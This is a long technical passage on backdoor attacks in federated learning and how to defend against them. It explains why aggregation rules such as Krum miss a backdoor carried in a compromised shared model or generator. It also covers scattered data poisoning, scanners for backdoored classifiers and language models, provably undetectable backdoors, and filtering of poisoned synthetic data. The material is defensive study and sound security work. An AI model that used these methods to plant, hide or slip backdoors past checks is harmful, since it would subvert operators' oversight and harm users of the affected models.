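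Many systems cannot run these comparisons because they use secure aggregation, which *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) notes prevents anyone from detecting anomalies in individual clients' submissions. Length limits are a partial exception, since a client could prove cryptographically that its update is short enough. In 2019, however, Sun and colleagues described doing this efficiently as an open research problem. An operator who uses secure aggregation therefore loses real protection against malicious clients, but very little against a compromised shared model.

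### Why the starting weights pass through

In the first round, the server sends every client the same weights, $w_0$. Client $k$ trains on its own data, which changes the weights by $\Delta_k$, and returns

$$w^k = w_0 + \Delta_k$$

The server applies some rule $A$ to the updates and adds the result to the weights it sent out:

$$w_1 = w_0 + A(\Delta_1, \ldots, \Delta_n)$$

The rule can reject, shrink or outvote any of the $\Delta$s, but $w_0$ stands outside it. Now suppose that an attacker has compromised the shared model, so that $w_0 = c + b$. Here $c$ is the weights an uncompromised model would have had, and $b$ is the difference the attack made. The result is

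$$w_1 = c + b + A(\Delta_1, \ldots, \Delta_n)$$

A perfect rule would identify every dishonest client and return the exact average of the honest updates. In this attack all the clients are honest, so this rule would return the ordinary average of all the updates, and $b$ would remain in the model. Only the clients' own training can reduce $b$.

Some implementations give the rule the returned models instead of the updates. For a rule that measures distances, such as Krum, this makes no difference, because the starting weights cancel:

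$$(w_0 + \Delta_i) - (w_0 + \Delta_j) = \Delta_i - \Delta_j$$

Each update $\Delta_k$ does depend on $b$, because clients that start from compromised weights train a little differently from clients that start from clean ones. A server that had updates from a clean start for comparison might detect the difference. But these rules compare clients only with one another or with earlier updates in the same training run, and all of those clients started from the same compromised model. The server can't solve this by giving each client a different starting model, because averaging works badly when the starting points differ.

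The argument is strongest when clients keep the original weights frozen and train only an adapter, a small set of extra parameters, as in many federated language-model projects. The server then compares changes to the adapter, while a backdoor in the frozen weights stays unchanged. Training the adapter might counteract the backdoor, but training on data without triggers does little to encourage this.

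### A worked example

Suppose a model consists of only two numbers, its skill at the main task and the strength of its backdoor. The values here are illustrative, not measured.

In a client-side attack, the model starts at (1.00, 0.00), so it has no backdoor. Nine of ten clients are honest and send updates of about (+0.30, 0.00), all within 0.02 of each other. The tenth sends (+0.30, +50.00) to produce a backdoor of strength 5 after averaging.

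With ten clients and one expected attacker, Krum scores each update by summing the squared distances to its seven nearest neighbours. Honest updates are at most 0.02 apart, so each scores at most 7 × 0.02² = 0.0028. The attacker's update is about 50 away from every other, so it scores about 7 × 50² = 17,500. Krum picks the update with the lowest score, which is an honest one, so the backdoor never enters the model.

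Now suppose the shared model was compromised before training began. All ten clients are honest, but they start from (1.00, 5.00). Their training improves the main task by about 0.30 and happens to weaken the backdoor by about 0.05.

| | Client-side attack | Compromised shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | (1.00, 0.00) | (1.00, 5.00) |
| Honest updates | Nine, about (+0.30, 0.00) | Ten, about (+0.30, −0.05) |
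| Attacker's update | (+0.30, +50.00) | None |
| Highest honest Krum score | 0.0028 | 0.0028 |
| Attacker's Krum score | About 17,500 | No attacker among the clients |
| Model after plain averaging | About (1.30, 5.00) | About (1.30, 4.95) |
| Model after Krum | About (1.30, 0.00) | About (1.30, 4.95) |

In the right-hand column, the backdoor would still have a strength of about 4.95 whichever of the ten updates Krum chose. The other rules do no better. All the updates are about 0.30 long, so clipping at a threshold of 1 shrinks none of them. They point in almost the same direction and have the same signs, so SignGuard has no basis for separating them. ClipCluster always splits the clients into two groups, so it discards some honest clients' updates without weakening the backdoor. A clipping threshold tight enough to halve every update would make things slightly worse, because the backdoor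 would fall only to 4.975.

If the clients went on removing 0.05 per round, the strength would fall to 2.50 after 50 rounds. That changes when the server also distils its model on the poisoned synthetic dataset, because distillation makes its own change, $d_t$, after the rule has finished:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + A(\Delta_1, \ldots, \Delta_n) + d_t$$

Suppose distillation restores 0.04 of backdoor strength per round. The first round then ends at 4.99 instead of 4.95, and after 50 rounds the strength is still 4.50. The clients receive the restored backdoor in their next starting model, so no client update contains it. The same is true when the server blends a foundation model's weights into the average after each round. A clean starting model would not solve the problem either, because $d_t$ can also introduce a backdoor, as it did in the ablation described earlier.

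### The rules in experiments

In a 2025 IJCNN paper, Li and colleagues tested all six defences against the foundation-model attack on images. All clients used the same model architecture. For each defence, the table gives the attack success rate in per cent, followed by the clean accuracy lost in percentage points.

| Setting | Client data | No defence | Norm threshold | Clipping and noise | Krum | ClipCluster | SignGuard | RFOUT |
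|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-silo, CIFAR-10 | IID | 93.83 | 72.42 / 3.14 | 80.24 / 15.28 | 93.36 / 1.72 | 92.83 / 0.50 | 92.77 / 0.21 | 92.84 / 0.02 |
| Cross-silo, CIFAR-10 | non-IID | 92.13 | 71.13 / 0.74 | 69.27 / 18.45 | 83.70 / 44.44 | 89.40 / 0.28 | 89.80 / 0.20 | 90.43 / 0.29 |
| Cross-silo, CIFAR-100 | IID | 87.31 | 70.13 / 3.46 | 67.18 / 15.90 | 87.09 / 1.14 | 89.00 / 0.08 | 88.99 / 0.00 | 88.98 / 0.12 |
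| Cross-silo, CIFAR-100 | non-IID | 83.37 | 45.51 / 3.75 | 43.74 / 3.99 | 79.17 / 12.74 | 79.99 / 0.45 | 81.12 / 0.19 | 81.50 / 0.02 |
| Cross-device, CIFAR-10 | IID | 96.36 | 95.53 / 4.41 | 96.29 / 6.41 | 96.32 / 0.30 | 96.37 / 0.12 | 96.39 / 0.02 | 96.35 / 0.24 |
| Cross-device, CIFAR-10 | non-IID | 93.54 | 89.50 / 12.90 | 90.16 / 16.93 | 92.74 / 17.05 | 95.92 / 10.07 | 92.92 / 0.38 | 92.72 / 0.06 |
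| Cross-device, CIFAR-100 | IID | 89.58 | 82.18 / 2.55 | 82.20 / 11.40 | 89.57 / 1.30 | 90.94 / 0.52 | 90.98 / 0.36 | 90.94 / 0.44 |
| Cross-device, CIFAR-100 | non-IID | 81.64 | 55.29 / 3.39 | 53.90 / 3.66 | 79.59 / 11.68 | 89.13 / 0.29 | 89.20 / 0.08 | 89.17 / 0.09 |

As the argument predicts, the attack success rate never fell below 79% under the four rules that select among clients (Krum, ClipCluster, SignGuard and RFOUT).

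Norm thresholds had more effect in some settings. On non-IID CIFAR-100 in the cross-silo system, a threshold cut the attack success rate from 83.37% to 45.51%, still far above the rate for an unattacked model, and lowered accuracy by only 3.75 points. On IID CIFAR-10 in the cross-device system, the threshold had almost no effect. In the worked example, shrinking honest updates preserves the backdoor. Li and colleagues say that clean updates contain little for a threshold to catch, which explains why the attack survives but not why it sometimes weakens this much. If the clients' training on real photographs helps the backdoor transfer, as suggested earlier for the label weight, a threshold that limits this training would also limit the backdoor.

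Adding noise changes the weights directly and doesn't rely on comparing updates, so it can damage $b$, but it also damages $c$. With IID CIFAR-10 in the cross-silo system, clipping with noise lowered accuracy by 15.28 points and still left an attack success rate of 80.24%, higher than with the threshold alone. Li and colleagues tuned each defence's settings but don't report the thresholds, so we can't tell from the table how much the noise itself contributed.

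Noise weakened the attack more on text. In the AG-News experiments with IID data and identical architectures, it cut the attack success rate from 76.07% to 40.25% but lowered accuracy by 11.50 points. A threshold left the success rate at 71.34%, and Krum left it at 75.21%. Li and colleagues did not report a rate for an unattacked text model, so some of the 40.25% may be ordinary misclassification by a model that noise has made less accurate. They also did not report results for ClipCluster, SignGuard or RFOUT on text.

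Li and colleagues write that they tuned each defence to keep the loss of accuracy within 10%, but the loss was greater in 11 of the table's 48 combinations of defence and setting. The worst case was Krum on non-IID CIFAR-10 in the cross-silo system, where accuracy fell by 44.44 points, so the slightly lower attack success rate there (83.70%) comes from a model too inaccurate to deploy.

Krum can cause a loss like this without any attack. Li, Ngai and Voigt trained a model on non-IID CIFAR-10 with 20 honest clients and the same degree of unevenness. Plain averaging reached 63.35% accuracy and Krum reached 27.09%. Krum keeps only one client's update per round, so when each client holds mostly a few classes, the model learns little about the others from that update. With IID data the gap was much smaller, with 80.19% for plain averaging and 72.04% for Krum.

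Mixed architectures gave similar results. Krum's largest loss of accuracy was 31.58 points, and the attack success rate stayed above 50% under every rule. On non-IID CIFAR-100 in the cross-silo system, the attack success rate was 64.77% under RFOUT, compared with 84.24% under ClipCluster and 84.76% under SignGuard. The 64.77% could be a misprint for 84.77%, and a single unexplained result is a poor reason to rely on RFOUT.

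Bi and Li print the same results for these defences, so their paper is not a second test. Their rates without a defence are different, though. For non-IID CIFAR-100 in the cross-device system, they give 89.24% instead of 81.64%. ClipCluster, SignGuard and RFOUT seem to strengthen the backdoor by more than seven points if the baseline is 81.64%, but leave it unchanged if the baseline is 89.24%. The two papers also describe different numbers of clients for CIFAR-100, even though their defence results are identical. Differences of a few points in the table are therefore not worth interpreting.

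The experiments also lack a useful control. The tables of defence results cover only the foundation-model attack, so they do not show whether the same implementations, with the same settings, would have stopped a client-side attack in the same system. If the defences had failed at that too, poor tuning could explain part of the result. This is less of a concern for the rules that select among clients, because the starting-weights argument applies however well they are tuned.

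### Poison scattered across honest clients

Scattered poisoning is a different attack that is easy to confuse with this one, and it also leaves every client honest. The poisoned examples are in the clients' own data. The clients might have downloaded a public dataset or collected text from users without knowing that an attacker had added to it. The shared model starts out clean, and the backdoor arrives through the client updates.

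Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, studied this case with two 7-billion-parameter language models, Vicuna and Llama 2. Ten clients trained adapters on question-and-answer data for 100 rounds. When 10% of all the training data carried the backdoor, the attack success rate was between 92.79% and 99.51%, whether the trigger was an ordinary English adverb or an odd token. When the poisoned data was spread evenly over all the clients, poisoning 2% of the training data was enough for a success rate above 70%.

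How well a defence worked depended on how many clients had poisoned data. Zhao and colleagues tested Krum and FreqFed, which looks for unusual frequency patterns in the updates. When fewer than half the clients were affected, both kept the attack success rate near zero and lowered accuracy by only 1 to 2% on average. Both failed once most clients were affected. A third defence, FoundationFL, adds artificial updates on the server and then applies a robust rule, such as the median, to the real and artificial updates together. With FoundationFL, the attack success rate rose with the number of affected clients even when they were fewer than half, much as it did without a defence.

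The abstract's claim that existing defences are "fundamentally ineffective" against this threat is too strong for Krum and FreqFed when affected clients are a minority. It fits when an attacker poisons a popular dataset that most clients use. Most updates then carry the backdoor, and Krum chooses an update close to the majority.

To follow the backdoor during training, Zhao and colleagues define a *backdoor signal-to-noise ratio*. They first estimate the direction in which the backdoor moves the model, by subtracting the average update of the clean clients from the average update of the affected clients and scaling the result to length 1:

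$$\hat v = \frac{\bar\Delta_{\text{affected}} - \bar\Delta_{\text{clean}}}{\|\bar\Delta_{\text{affected}} - \bar\Delta_{\text{clean}}\|}$$

They then split the combined update, $\Delta$, into a part that lies along this direction, $\Delta_{\parallel}$, and the remainder, and compare the squared lengths:

$$\text{BSNR} = \frac{\|\Delta_{\parallel}\|^2}{\|\Delta - \Delta_{\parallel}\|^2}$$

For example, if the combined update moves the model by 0.1 in the backdoor direction and 0.3 in all other directions together, the ratio is 0.01 / 0.09, or about 0.11.

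During training the ratio rose quickly, peaked, and then declined slowly. The ratio can decline while the backdoor remains, because training changes a model in proportion to its remaining error, and a model that has learned the backdoor has little error left on the triggered examples. With the usual loss, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the attacker's output, the gradient with respect to that output's raw score has size 1 − *p*, which falls from 0.90 at *p* = 0.10 to 0.01 at *p* = 0.99. By then an affected client's update consists almost entirely of ordinary learning and looks like a clean client's. An operator who starts checking for outliers late in training could therefore find nothing unusual, even though the model already has a backdoor.

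The highest ratio reached in training also grew with the share of affected clients until about half were affected, and then fell. Zhao and colleagues attribute the fall to how the ratio is measured, since the average of only a few clean clients is an unreliable reference. The ratio also peaked earlier in training when more clients were affected.

This ratio is useful for analysis, but an operator could not use it as an alarm, because calculating it requires knowing which clients have poisoned data. It has no meaning when the shared model is compromised, because every client has clean data and starts from the same compromised model, which leaves no two groups to subtract. The 50% threshold does not carry over either, because an honest majority does not protect against a backdoor that every honest client already has.

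The two attacks also call for different checks. Under scattered poisoning, a client can look for poisoned examples in its own data, and ProtegoFed, a defence covered later, filters them out. When the backdoor comes from the shared model, the same search would find nothing because the clients' data is clean.

### Checks that the argument does not rule out

The starting-weights argument applies to any rule that looks for differences between clients, whether it measures length, distance, angle, sign or frequency. A new rule of this kind might be much better at catching malicious clients, but a backdoor shared by all clients would still give it no difference to detect.

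Other rules score each update against data the server holds, for example by testing whether the update improves accuracy on that data. Xu and colleagues describe several such rules and note that suitable data is often unavailable. In a system that relies on a foundation model, the obvious substitute is the synthetic dataset, which may itself be the source of the backdoor. Scoring updates against it could reward clients for keeping the backdoor. Real, clean data would avoid that problem, but a model with a backdoor will still pass the test if the data contains no triggers.

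Outlier checks can still work if the server compares something other than clients. In the main image experiment, poisoned images were a minority of the synthetic dataset, so the rest could serve as a reference, and a check for mismatched labels would have a good chance of finding the poisoned ones. Within the target class, however, poisoned images may have outnumbered clean ones. A check for unusual images in that class alone would then have the same problem as comparing clients, because most of what it compared would be poisoned.

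A defender can also compare how a single model processes different inputs. Bi and Li argue for moving the search from clients to activations, the values a network's internal units produce for a given input. They report that triggered inputs produce abnormally large activations wherever the backdoor came from, so their defence puts an upper bound on these values. Pruning removes suspect units after training. Neither method needs the clients to differ from one another, but both depend on triggered inputs behaving differently from ordinary ones inside the model, and an attacker might find a trigger for which that is not true.

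## Checking the shared model before it is used

Comparing clients cannot reveal a backdoor that they all inherited, so an operator has to check the shared model before the server uses it. The available checks depend on how the operator gets the model. If the server calls it through a provider's interface, the operator sees only requests and responses, whereas downloading the weights lets the operator inspect every parameter. Some checks need that access. The scanner described in Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), for example, works only with the model files.

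### Models called through an interface

To request synthetic data, the server fills in a template, adds a system prompt and perhaps some demonstrations, and sends the result to the provider through a software library or gateway. The response returns by the same route, and another program turns it into labelled examples. An attacker who can change the text anywhere along this path can poison the data without changing the model. The federated experiments produced most of their poisoned data this way.

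The operator should keep the system prompt fixed, have a second person review it, and store it where any change needs approval. The malicious instructions in the experiments were explicit, so a reviewer would be unlikely to miss them. Changed labels on a few demonstrations would be easier to overlook, so the review should cover the demonstrations too. In a system like GPT-FL, it should also cover the prompts for both models. These measures don't protect against text added after the approved template leaves storage.

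Access control limits who can edit the templates, the gateway and the finished dataset, and who can use the provider account. It keeps out strangers and most employees, but it does not stop a malicious administrator, an attacker with an administrator's password, or a compromised software library that runs with the server's permissions.

To detect inserted text, the operator should log the complete, exact text of each request at the last point under its control and compare it with the approved template before using the response. Logging the request when the application builds it would miss malicious text that the gateway adds afterward. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) makes the related point that a secret in the system prompt does not protect an attacker from a defender who can see every input. With a hosted model, the operator can't see every input, because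 the provider may add its own instructions.

The operator can also repeat part of the generation in an independent session, with a different machine, account and network route, and compare the results. Suppose poisoned images replace clean ones, as they may have done in the main image experiment by Li and colleagues. In a repeat batch of 500 images, a clean session would produce about 50 labelled as the target class, and chance would rarely move that count by more than 20. A compromised session with that experiment's poisoning ratio of 20% would produce about 140. At 5% it would produce about 73, which is still noticeable, but at 1% the count would be about 55, well within the range of chance. If the attacker balanced the classes, the operator would instead have to check whether the labels match the images.

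Repeating the request does not help if the provider's model is compromised, because both sessions would return poisoned data. The operator could use another provider's model for the second batch, but two uncompromised models also produce different data, so a difference between the batches would be harder to interpret.

### Provenance, hashes and signatures for downloaded weights

A downloaded model usually comes with code, a tokenizer and configuration files. Microsoft distinguishes tampering with the code from poisoning the weights. An attacker can hide malware in a model file so that loading the model runs it, and ordinary malware scanners are the first defence against that. These scanners do not detect a backdoor in the weights, because it involves no malicious code. The checks below should cover all the files, since any of them could also contain a malicious system prompt.

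A provenance record lists who trained the model, which earlier model they started from, what data and code they used, and who has changed it since. If someone later discovers that a dataset was poisoned, the operator can check whether the model depends on it. But the record can be incomplete or false, and it cannot list poison that the developer never noticed.

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. Changing even one parameter changes the hash, and with a modern hash function nobody can feasibly construct another file with the same hash. The operator compares the download's hash with the one the publisher lists to detect whether someone altered or swapped the file along the way. Hospitals in a federation can also compare hashes with one another to confirm that the server sent them all the same starting model. But an attacker who controls the publisher's download page could replace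 both the file and its hash.

Digital signatures deal with that problem. The publisher signs the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. A valid signature shows that someone holding the private key approved this exact file, but it is no evidence that the training was clean. A publisher that unknowingly trains on poisoned data will sign the backdoored model. Similarly, if a server trains a classifier on a poisoned synthetic dataset and signs the classifier before sending it out, all ten hospitals would verify the signature successfully and install the backdoor.

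### How few poisoned documents are enough

Publishers could easily miss the poison because very little of it is needed. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on text that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each of these contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then random tokens (words or fragments of words), to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger.

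The measure of the attack's success was the rise in perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of more than 50 meant noticeably degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest but needed no more poisoned documents.

For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. If ordinary documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, the training set would contain roughly 155 million documents, and an auditor who read 10,000 at random would have about a 1.6% chance of finding a poisoned one.

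Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. An operator therefore cannot count on extra synthetic data to dilute the poison. The federated experiments do not show whether this holds for their classifiers, because Li and colleagues varied the poisoning ratio in a dataset of fixed size, so the number and share of poisoned images rose together.

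These results do not show that 250 documents would compromise a finished commercial model. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the pretraining backdoors would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. Those backdoors also caused only simple behaviour, such as writing gibberish. Mislabelling data in response to an ordinary request is more complicated, and training a generator to do it might take more poisoned documents.

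### Scanning a classifier with Neural Cleanse

A defender who has the weights can search them for a backdoor directly. In 2019, Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, introduced an early method for doing this with classifiers. The idea is that a backdoor acts as a shortcut. It should take a large change to make a clean classifier label a fracture "healthy", but if the classifier has a backdoor, a small square in the corner is enough. The search has three steps, which *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) sets out:

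1. Choose a class, and use optimisation to find the smallest pattern that makes the classifier assign images from other classes to it.
2. Repeat this for every class, which gives one candidate trigger per class.
3. Compare the sizes of the candidates and look for one that is much smaller than the rest.

The size $s_c$ of the candidate for class $c$ is its L1 norm, the sum of its absolute values. The scanner turns the sizes into an anomaly index:

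$$I_c = \frac{|s_c - \mathrm{median}(s)|}{1.4826 \times \mathrm{MAD}}$$

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the sizes from their own median. An unusually small candidate with an index above 2 counts as a real trigger.

Suppose the hospitals' ten-class classifier gives candidate sizes of 9 for "healthy" and 60, 64, 66, 70, 72, 75, 77, 80 and 82 for the other classes. The median is 71 and the MAD is 6.5, so "healthy" has an index of 62 / (1.4826 × 6.5) = 6.4. No other class exceeds 1.2. The scanner therefore reports a backdoor that targets "healthy".

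A threshold of 2 can flag many clean models. If sizes follow a normal distribution, the factor 1.4826 makes the index roughly the number of standard deviations from the median. About 2.3% of clean classes would then fall at least two standard deviations below the median by chance. If the classes were also independent, the check would wrongly flag about one in five clean ten-class models and about nine in ten clean 100-class models. Real sizes may not follow this distribution, so an operator should measure the false-alarm rate on clean classifiers of the same kind.

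False alarms occur in practice. *Pick your Poison* (2023) describes a CIFAR-10 classifier for which the reconstructed trigger looked like an actual airplane, so the model answered "airplane". The paper also reports that the optimisation can get stuck and miss the kind of patch trigger that Neural Cleanse was designed to find. *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024) reports experiments with a different kind of attack in which the index never exceeded 2 for any class, although the models had backdoors.

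Neural Cleanse needs access to the model's weights, and *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that the computation it requires grows in proportion to the number of classes. Neural Cleanse also assumes that the trigger works on inputs from any class. The tennis-ball backdoor in *Backdoor Threats from Compromised Foundation Models to Federated Learning* affected only dogs, so the scanner would be searching for the wrong kind of trigger. The white-square trigger used in another of the federated experiments fits the assumption much better.

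The clients may be better placed to run this scan than the server, because they receive the classifier's weights and have real, clean images, while the server may have only the suspect synthetic dataset. If the server distils on synthetic data, the clients should repeat the scan in later rounds, since distillation can introduce a backdoor after training starts.

### Scanning a language model

A language model has no short list of classes to go through. It chooses each token from a vocabulary that often exceeds 32,000, and the trigger could be any sequence of tokens. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, the paper behind Microsoft's scanner, narrow the search by extracting memorised training data from the model:

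1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn in a chat and lets it continue, 510 times with different sampling settings. Backdoored models often reproduce poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
2. It groups outputs that share strings of characters, keeps strings that appear in at least 33% of a group, and joins the ones that overlap. The largest group supplies the candidate triggers.
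3. It puts each candidate in front of ordinary questions and scores how much the model then behaves as if a trigger were present.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and compares the model's answers with and without each one. If any candidate changes the answers by more than a set amount, the scanner reports a backdoor.

The score in the third step is a loss, so a lower value is more suspicious:

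$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\big]$$

$P$ is the set of questions, $x$ is the candidate, and $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are weights. The attention term is low when the question's tokens attend little to the candidate, which is expected of a real trigger because backdoored models tend to process it separately from the rest of the input. The entropy term is low when the model is nearly certain of each next token, as it is when a backdoor always produces the same sentence. The divergence term is low when the candidate makes the model's usual answer unlikely. The scanner doesn't need to recover the exact trigger, since part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor.

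Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of 41 models (88%) that had learned to repeat a fixed hostile sentence, and 5 of 6 that had learned to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so small a sample, a scanner with a true false-alarm rate of about 20% would still have a 5% chance of the same result. The 41 models also shared one trigger and one hostile sentence, so the detection rate for other backdoors could be quite different.

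The scanner needs the weights and tokenizer, but it only runs the model and does no training. Its first three steps need no knowledge of the backdoor's behaviour, though Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the whole scanner this way. In the fourth step, they used one measure for fixed sentences and a security checker for code, so a defender needs some idea of what harm to measure.

Microsoft says the scanner works best when a trigger leads to a fixed response, and that nobody has yet explored its use on multimodal models. A backdoor triggered by a topic may also leave no recurring string for the scanner to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) sampled 512 outputs from a model with a backdoor about Harry Potter, and only one had anything to do with it. That experiment used a single sampling setting, so it tested the idea behind the scanner's first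 step and not the complete scanner.

These limits matter for a compromised generator. An attacker who alters its weights would want it to poison the data whenever the operator makes an ordinary request for training examples. That request would act as the trigger, and the output would be thousands of different examples, so the scanner would have no rare string or fixed response to detect. The scanner is better suited to a downloaded model that clients will fine-tune and use as a chatbot, although the 70-billion-parameter models at the nuclear-weapons laboratories are five times as large as any it was tested on.

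Other scanners check different kinds of download, such as adapters. *PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark of 13,300 benign and backdoored adapters and a classifier that tells them apart from their weights alone. The classifier was 99% accurate for classification tasks and 100% accurate for text generation. If half the test adapters were benign, 99% accuracy would mean a false-alarm rate of at most 2%. But if one public adapter in 1,000 had a backdoor, a 2% rate would produce about 20 false alarms for every backdoored adapter. PEFTGuard also cannot detect a backdoor in the frozen model that the adapter attaches to.

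*Patronus* (2025) searches pretrained language models for triggers that would carry over to the tasks users fine-tune them for. At its most thorough setting, it found 98.85% to 100% of token-level triggers and 77.01% to 86.32% of word-level triggers across three attacks, and took 12 to 32 hours. A faster version took less than five hours, but even at its most thorough setting it found as few as 58.62% of word-level triggers. These percentages don't measure how often it would raise an alarm on a clean model.

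### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better scanners might close some of these gaps, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors cannot be detected by any efficient test, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. Their result depends on how much the defender can see.

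An attacker can provably hide a backdoor in any classifier from a defender who can only send queries, assuming that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse). The attacker adds a check that treats one part of the input as a message and another part as its digital signature, and changes the classifier's answer if the signature is valid. Only someone with the private key can produce a valid signature, so no efficient test can find even one input on which the original and altered classifiers disagree. A defender with the weights might notice the check, because the construction does not hide it, but still could not activate the backdoor.

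The result for a defender who sees everything is stronger but covers far fewer models. The main example is Random Fourier Features, a method that trains a network with one hidden layer:

$$h(x) = \mathrm{sgn}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)\Big)$$

Training adjusts only the output weights $w_i$. The method draws $g_i$ and $b_i$ at random and leaves them fixed. An attacker can instead draw them from a distribution tied to a secret key, so that adding the key to any input shifts the angle inside every cosine by about 180°. For example, an angle of 36°, whose cosine is 0.81, becomes 216°, whose cosine is −0.81. Every term in the sum changes sign, so the sum does too, and the classification flips.

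The proof assumes that certain lattice problems, on which much post-quantum cryptography relies, are hard to solve. If they are, no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored network from a clean one, even with access to all the weights and training data. Goldwasser and colleagues also construct a similar backdoor for a one-layer network that uses ReLU, another common activation function, assuming that a statistical problem called sparse PCA is hard.

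The theorem for full access does not apply to foundation models such as Llama or Stable Diffusion, because gradient descent adjusts all of their many layers. Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept, but it shows a weakness in even the best provenance record. A publisher could prove cryptographically that it ran the stated algorithm on the stated data, and the model could still have a backdoor if the attacker changed only the random numbers. To rule this out, the customer would have to supply those numbers or get proof that the publisher generated them honestly.

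An attacker who can influence a model only through the labels of poisoned data cannot get this kind of protection, as Kaneko shows. If a certain number of labelled examples can teach a model to recognise the trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and recognise it too. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the trigger followed a rule that the models could learn, attackers installed it with 86% to 94% accuracy and defenders reconstructed it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule was too hard to learn, neither did better than chance. However, the defender needs examples that are known to contain the trigger, and there may be none before an attack is discovered.

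This is a reason for a federated server to train a small starting classifier on generated data instead of downloading a finished one. The server then chooses the random numbers itself, and a compromised generator can affect the classifier only through the data. The protection is incomplete because the generator controls both the images or text and their labels, and Kaneko's proof does not cover inputs that an attacker has optimised against a secret key. Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that has used this method to make a trigger cryptographically hard to recover.

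## Filtering poisoned examples out of the data

A filter checks each training example separately and discards suspicious ones before anyone trains on them. Because it looks for bad examples rather than bad clients, it can work even when every client is honest.

Who should run the filter depends on where the poisoned examples are. When a compromised generator poisons the synthetic dataset, the server should filter that dataset before using it for pre-training or distillation, and in FedMD the clients could filter it too. In scattered poisoning, each client has to run the filter itself. If the attacker puts the backdoor directly into downloaded weights, there may be no poisoned examples to remove.

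### Simple checks on synthetic data

The generator attacks described so far rely on wrong labels, so the server can check the labels with an independent model. The server gives the model each image without its label and discards the image if the model's prediction differs from the label.

Suppose 1,800 of 10,000 images are poisoned, as in the main image experiment by Li and colleagues. Assume, for illustration, that the independent model classifies 95% of the clean images correctly and predicts the attacker's label for 3% of the poisoned ones.

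| | Before | Discarded | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 8,200 | 410 | 7,790 |
| Poisoned images | 1,800 | 1,746 | 54 |
| Total | 10,000 | 2,156 | 7,844 |

The poisoned share falls from 18% to 0.7%. Li and colleagues never tested fewer than 90 poisoned images, so their results don't show whether the remaining 54 could still create a backdoor. The check also discards 5% of the clean data, probably including many unusual images that would have been useful for training. It would discard a larger share of clean medical scans, which a general-purpose model classifies less well. At 80% accuracy, the server would lose 1,640 clean images.

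A second model could check the 7,844 images that remain. If it had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, it would leave about two poisoned images and remove another 390 clean ones. In practice, two models often make mistakes on the same images, so the second check would probably help less. Neither model should come from the same source as the generator, because a model with the same backdoor would assign the attacker's label to nearly all 1,800 poisoned images.

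Instead of discarding suspicious images, the server could correct their labels. A triggered image with the right label teaches the classifier to ignore the trigger. *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (2023) describes REACT, a defence that applies the same idea to text by adding examples in the attacker's style with labels other than the target. However, correcting labels would leave the 410 clean images in the dataset with wrong labels.

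People can also check a classification dataset by hand, and they only need to look at a small sample because all the poisoned images have the target label. If 90 poisoned images replaced clean ones, they would make up about 8% of the target class. A reviewer who looked at 50 random images from each class, 500 in total, would have about a 99% chance of seeing at least one poisoned image. Clean generators also make labelling mistakes, though, so the reviewer should look for mistakes that have something in common.

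None of these label checks would catch a clean-label attack, in which the labels are correct. To find one, the defender has to look for a pattern that occurs mostly with one label. Suppose 40% of the texts in a dataset have the target label, and an odd word appears in 20 texts, all with that label. The probability of this by chance is 0.4²⁰, or about 1 in 90 million. But if the word appears in only five texts, the probability is about 1%, and a dataset with 10,000 words that rare would contain about 100 such coincidences. Ordinary topic words also occur mostly with particular labels (such as "football" with sport), so someone has to review the flagged words.

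*Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) automates part of this search. Its method selects suspicious examples with CUBE, a filter described below, then looks for words, phrases or sentence structures that are unusually common among them. The paper doesn't report how accurately CUBE selected the examples, so its results measure only how well the whole defence worked.

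Images need different checks. A white square that is always in the same corner would show up in the average image of the target class, but a tennis ball that moves around would not. The server could find the ball by running an object detector and counting how often each object occurs with each label.

Data from a second generator can help distinguish a trigger from an ordinary association. Two clean generators will differ in style, but topic words should go with the same labels in both datasets. An odd word that goes with "sport" in one dataset but with no particular label in the other deserves a closer look. The defender can also train a classifier on each dataset and use it to relabel the other. A classifier trained on a compromised dataset would be backdoored, but it would mislabel the other dataset only where the trigger happened to appear.

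### Filters that use a language model

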